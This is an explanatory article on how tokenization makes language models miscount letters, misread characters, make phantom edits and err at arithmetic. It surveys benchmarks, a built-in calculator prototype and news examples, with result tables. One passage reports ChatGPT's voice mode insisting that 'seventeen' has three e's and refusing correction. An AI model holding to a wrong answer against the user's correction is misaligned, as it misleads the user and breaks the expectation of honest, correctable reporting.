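Google shows AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. Language Log's *AI Overview jokes* (February 2025) describes a query for chemical elements whose names end in "um" but not "ium". One AI Overview gave aluminum as the only one, but the correct answers also include platinum, tantalum, molybdenum and lanthanum.

Similar errors were still appearing in May 2026, when an AI Overview counted two p's in "Google", according to PC Gamer's *'There are two 'P's in the word Google'* (2026). TechRound lists others, including an r in "poop" and "journalism" spelled out as "j o u r n a d i s m". Another AI Overview correctly counted one p in the US president's surname but spelled it "t r p u m", so the correct count evidently didn't depend on a correct spelling. Google told TechCrunch that counting within words was a known difficulty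 for language models and that it was working on a fix.

Most of the models Fu and colleagues tested rarely made this kind of mistake. The phrasing may explain the difference. They asked for a count of every letter, whereas a question about the p's in "Google" implies that there are some.

Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, reported in June that ChatGPT still had trouble counting the three n's in the days of the week. Yank-Jacobs doubts that tokens are to blame, because "strawberry" is a common word and its tokens must be familiar however a tokenizer divides it. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that models miscount because they have rarely seen a token, and Fu and colleagues' results support it. But seeing a token frequently doesn't reveal its spelling, so the objection doesn't affect the main explanation.

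The latest widely shared example dates from September 2026. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode says "seventeen" has three e's, when it has four, and refuses to be corrected. ChatGPT insisted on three even after spelling the word correctly, letter by letter. Once the word was spelled out, the letters were no longer obscured by tokenization, so ChatGPT's last mistake was either miscounting them or sticking to an answer it had already given.

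ChatGPT told the user that it was running GPT-6. According to Landymore's article, an OpenAI employee replied that the voice mode used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can hand difficult questions to a stronger model but hadn't done so here. The video is therefore not evidence about GPT-6. The handoff is a workaround, but neither the question, which looked easy, nor the user's objections triggered it.

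### Reasoning as a workaround

A model that writes out a word letter by letter can then count from the written letters, provided it spells the word correctly. A thread on Google's developer forum, *How many rs in strawberrry*, describes a failure on the misspelled word in its title, which has four r's. An early-2025 version of Gemini that reasons before answering repeated the misspelling correctly as a whole, but then listed the letters of the normal spelling and accurately counted three r's in that list. GPT-4o also answered three.

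Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *SUBTOKENTEST*, measured how far reasoning helps on tasks with more practical use than counting r's. Their benchmark has ten kinds of task, with 1,700 problems in the main test. In one, a model has to hide the middle digits of phone and credit card numbers. Another uses a board from Gomoku, a game won by placing five stones in a row. Each square is written as W for white, B for black or E for empty, so a row might read EBWWBEBEBWEWEWE. The tokenizer merges the letters of neighbouring squares, so the model has to work out which square each letter belongs to.

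They tested nine models. GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen 2.5 models answered without the long reasoning that GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and two smaller DeepSeek models produce first. o4-mini, an OpenAI model of 2025, ran once at low effort and once at high effort. The set-up includes no tool for running code. These are the percentages of answers exactly right for the larger models:

| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | o4-mini, low effort | o4-mini, high effort |
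|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a text as a log of keystrokes | 86 | 95 | 90 | 99 | 95 | 96 |
| Rebuild a text from keystrokes, including deletions | 0 | 94 | 0 | 100 | 95 | 98 |
| Encode or decode a cipher | 30 | 43 | 25 | 40 | 14 | 38 |
| Convert DNA, RNA or protein sequences | 77 | 85 | 32 | 97 | 86 | 98 |
| Restore text with look-alike characters swapped in | 70 | 77 | 79 | 91 | 20 | 47 |
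| Mask digits in sensitive numbers | 54 | 96 | 59 | 98 | 86 | 88 |
| Draw a table with aligned columns | 41 | 24 | 21 | 36 | 34 | 59 |
| Read the structure of a tree diagram | 78 | 95 | 43 | 96 | 83 | 95 |
| Read positions on a Sokoban game map | 79 | 99 | 48 | 98 | 74 | 89 |
| Find diagonal lines in Gomoku | 30 | 81 | 34 | 94 | 42 | 97 |

In the tenth kind of task, a model must find every difference between two pictures made of typed symbols. Scores range from 0 to 1, with penalties for both missed and invented differences. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.07 and GPT-4 scored 0.04, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.97 and GPT-5 scored 0.98.

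GPT-5 differs from GPT-4 in much more than reasoning, so the two columns for o4-mini give a cleaner comparison. More effort improved its score on every task. On diagonal lines in Gomoku, accuracy rose from 42% to 97%, while the average response grew from about 2,300 tokens to about 15,300. But on keystrokes and masked digits, low effort was almost as good as high.

Reasoning did not fix every failure. No large model aligned more than 59% of its tables correctly, and DeepSeek-R1 did worse at this than DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5's answers to the ciphers were on average 96% similar to the correct ones, but only 40% were exactly right, since a single wrong character in a long text counts as a failure.

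Hou and colleagues designed the tasks to need little reasoning, so that errors would reflect the difficulty of reading characters inside tokens. The keystroke results suggest that they only partly succeeded. DeepSeek-V3 turned text into keystrokes correctly 86% of the time, so it knew most of the spellings. It scored zero at turning keystrokes into text, which also requires keeping track of deletions. Hou and colleagues didn't run the same problems with each character as its own token, which would have shown how many of the errors were caused by tokenization.

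The four small models did badly throughout, and all scored 0% on rebuilding text from keystrokes. The smaller DeepSeek reasoning model, with seven billion parameters, did worse on most tasks than the Qwen model of the same size, which answered without long reasoning. In the 32-billion-parameter models, reasoning raised accuracy on some tasks, including Sokoban maps (from 37% to 69%), but lowered it on diagonal Gomoku lines (from 35% to 27%).

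Probes of the smaller Qwen model suggest one reason misspelled words are difficult. The count of each letter in a word became readable within the first two or three layers, but this information was less complete for words with swapped characters than for normal words, and least complete for random letters.

### When more reasoning makes answers worse

Hou and colleagues then controlled the length of reasoning directly. They gave the seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model biological sequences of 20 units to convert and set an exact number of reasoning tokens, from 256 to 16,384. They inserted the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop early, and cut the reasoning off if it ran over.

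The answers became more similar to the correct sequence as the limit rose from 256 to 512 tokens. They changed little between 1,024 and 2,048, where the model used the extra tokens to check its work. Above 2,048, the answers became much worse, and the model introduced new mistakes.

This curve comes from one small model on one kind of task, and forcing a model to continue after it has finished may cause it to abandon correct answers. A model that stops on its own may behave differently. o4-mini improved from 86% to 98% on these sequences with more effort. But larger models can still waste effort. DeepSeek-R1 once used more than 12,000 tokens repeatedly going over a simple row of a Gomoku board.

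The newest model in the main test is GPT-5, from August 2025, and OpenAI has released several models since. The scores show that reasoning can overcome much of the difficulty, but they don't measure what current models can do.

### Replacing a word with itself

A workaround based on reasoning relies on the model recognizing when two token sequences spell the same text. Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee tested this in *Say Anything but This* (2026), using open Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 270 million to 30 billion parameters. They bracketed 5% of the content words in news articles and told the models to replace those words and leave everything else unchanged.

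In more than 11,000 replacements, the models sometimes made what Ayoobi and colleagues call phantom edits, which change the tokens but not the word. For example, a model might replace the single token "unbelievable" with the three tokens un|bel|ievable, which the network handles as different numbers. Both large and small models made phantom edits.

Ayoobi and colleagues sorted these cases into eight types, such as splitting an acronym (HIV into H|IV), separating a plural s, or replacing a token that begins with a space with one that doesn't. In a closer study of one Gemma model, 72% of the phantom edits replaced one token with another, mostly because of a space. About 20% split the word into more tokens, and 2% merged tokens.

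They conclude that the models mistake a change of tokens for a change of word. The largest group may have a simpler explanation. In "on [February]", the word follows a bracket. When a model drops the brackets, the word follows a space and normally becomes a different token. If the comparison used the tokens from the bracketed text, a model that ignored the instruction and copied the word would appear to have made a phantom edit. Copying doesn't explain un|bel|ievable as easily.

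The researchers also barred the models from using tokens that had appeared in phantom edits. These edits fell to between 0% and 5% of cases, partly as a direct result of the ban. Most models also left fewer words completely unchanged, which is more informative because it shows they could find real replacements when the easiest output was unavailable.

Ayoobi and colleagues test a single editing instruction and leave the effect on chains of thought for later work, although their title refers to reasoning. Phantom edits would matter in a chain of thought if a model revised a step, produced the same text with different tokens, and continued as if it had corrected something.

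### Steps, code and calculators for arithmetic

Writing out a sum column by column removes most of the difficulty with digits. To add 555 and 445, a model can write that 5 + 5 makes 10, put down 0 and carry 1, then use the written carry when it adds the next column. Even with maximal reasoning, GPT-5 got a few of Kreitner and colleagues' long additions wrong. Such errors can come from miscopying a digit or losing track of a column. Writing out every sum also takes many more tokens.

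A program adds whole numbers of any length exactly, but the model still has to write one, copy the numbers into it, and copy the result into its answer. Tokenization affects both copying steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro's remaining mistakes in *AI-rithmetic* arose at steps like these. ChatGPT's voice mode failed similarly on "seventeen" when it didn't pass the question on.

Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, removed the decision by building a calculator into the network. They inserted it near the beginning of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and trained only the added parts, which have 17 million parameters. The calculation has three stages:

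- When the user's message ends, a small trained network reads the two numbers and the operation from the model's activations and writes them as separate digits.
- Ordinary arithmetic code, running on the same chip as the model, computes the exact result.
- Another trained network feeds the result into the activations for the answer, using learned weights that can fall to nearly zero when the text needs no arithmetic.

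The model writes no intermediate steps and calls no outside program. Dietz and Klakow tested it on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division with numbers of up to five digits, and compared it with a Llama model that had the same number of added parameters and the same training examples but no calculator:

| Operation | Without calculator | With calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 99% |
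| Subtraction | 88% | 99% |
| Multiplication | 22% | 99% |
| Division | 75% | 98% |
| Overall | 70% | 99% |

The tokenizer mattered even when the model had a perfect calculator. Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left, so the fourth digit of a number is always the first digit of the second token, but its place value depends on the number's length. When Dietz and Klakow lined up the calculator's digits from the right, as people do on paper, training often failed. Training worked when they lined up the digits from the left and had the code shift the number afterwards.

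The calculator has a maximum number length, which designers must set before training. Dietz and Klakow's version handles ten digits, so it couldn't do the 75-digit sums in *AI-rithmetic*. For longer numbers, they suggest calling an outside tool, but then the model must again recognise when to call it. They trained their version on simple questions with one operation each, and left for later work the word problems in which a model must first work out what to calculate. It is a research prototype, not a feature of a commercial product.

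### Reversed facts in products

The evidence on reversed facts in products is much older. Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-4 on celebrities and their parents in 2023, and it answered without long reasoning or web search. GPT-4's score isn't representative of models released two or three years later.

Web search ought to help with reversed facts, because models reverse facts in the prompt much more reliably than facts stored in their weights. If a search for a parent's name brings up a page that mentions the child, the model only has to read the answer. The search can still fail if the page is hard to find or the name is common.

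Reasoning should help less reliably with reversed facts. A model asked for the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer could list well-known actors, recall each one's mother, and stop at Tom Cruise. It would then only need to recall facts from child to parent, the direction it knows. Lin and colleagues' multiple-choice results fit this idea, but their questions supplied the candidates. Without those, the model has to think of the right person first, and the parent's name may not help it much.

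These are expectations drawn from experiments on other models, and testing them on a current product would require new examples. Tom Cruise and his mother are now the standard example for reversed facts, as "strawberry" is for letters. Discussions of the reversal curse state the fact in both orders, so a model trained on them could answer correctly without being better at reversing facts in general. A fair test would use less famous families, or invented facts added during fine-tuning, and would report results separately with and without reasoning and search.

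The table brings together the most informative results for each failure. A dash marks a condition for which these studies give no result.

| Failure | Direct answer | With reasoning | With tools | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters in a word | "Strawberry" usually right by 2026; "cranberry" wrong in GPT-5.5, "seventeen" wrong in ChatGPT's voice mode | Right if the model spells the word correctly; an early-2025 Gemini model corrected a misspelling and miscounted | — | February 2025 to September 2026; single chats |
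| Counting letters in a long sentence | GPT-4o: 56 instead of 50 | — | GPT-4o supplied a program that counted correctly | December 2024; single chat |
| Reading characters in longer texts (diagonal lines in Gomoku) | DeepSeek-V3 30%, GPT-4 34% | DeepSeek-R1 81%, GPT-5 94% | — | January 2026; models from 2023 to 2025 |
| Digits in long additions | GPT-5, minimal reasoning: 76.6% | GPT-5, maximal reasoning: 98.4% | Gemini 2.5 Pro with code: far fewer errors, but some missed tool calls and miscopied results | 2025 and February 2026 |
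| Digits in short calculations | Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B: 70% | — | Llama 3.1 8B with built-in calculator: 99% | 2025; research prototype |
| Reversed facts | GPT-4: 79% from child to parent, 33% from parent to child | — | — | 2023 |
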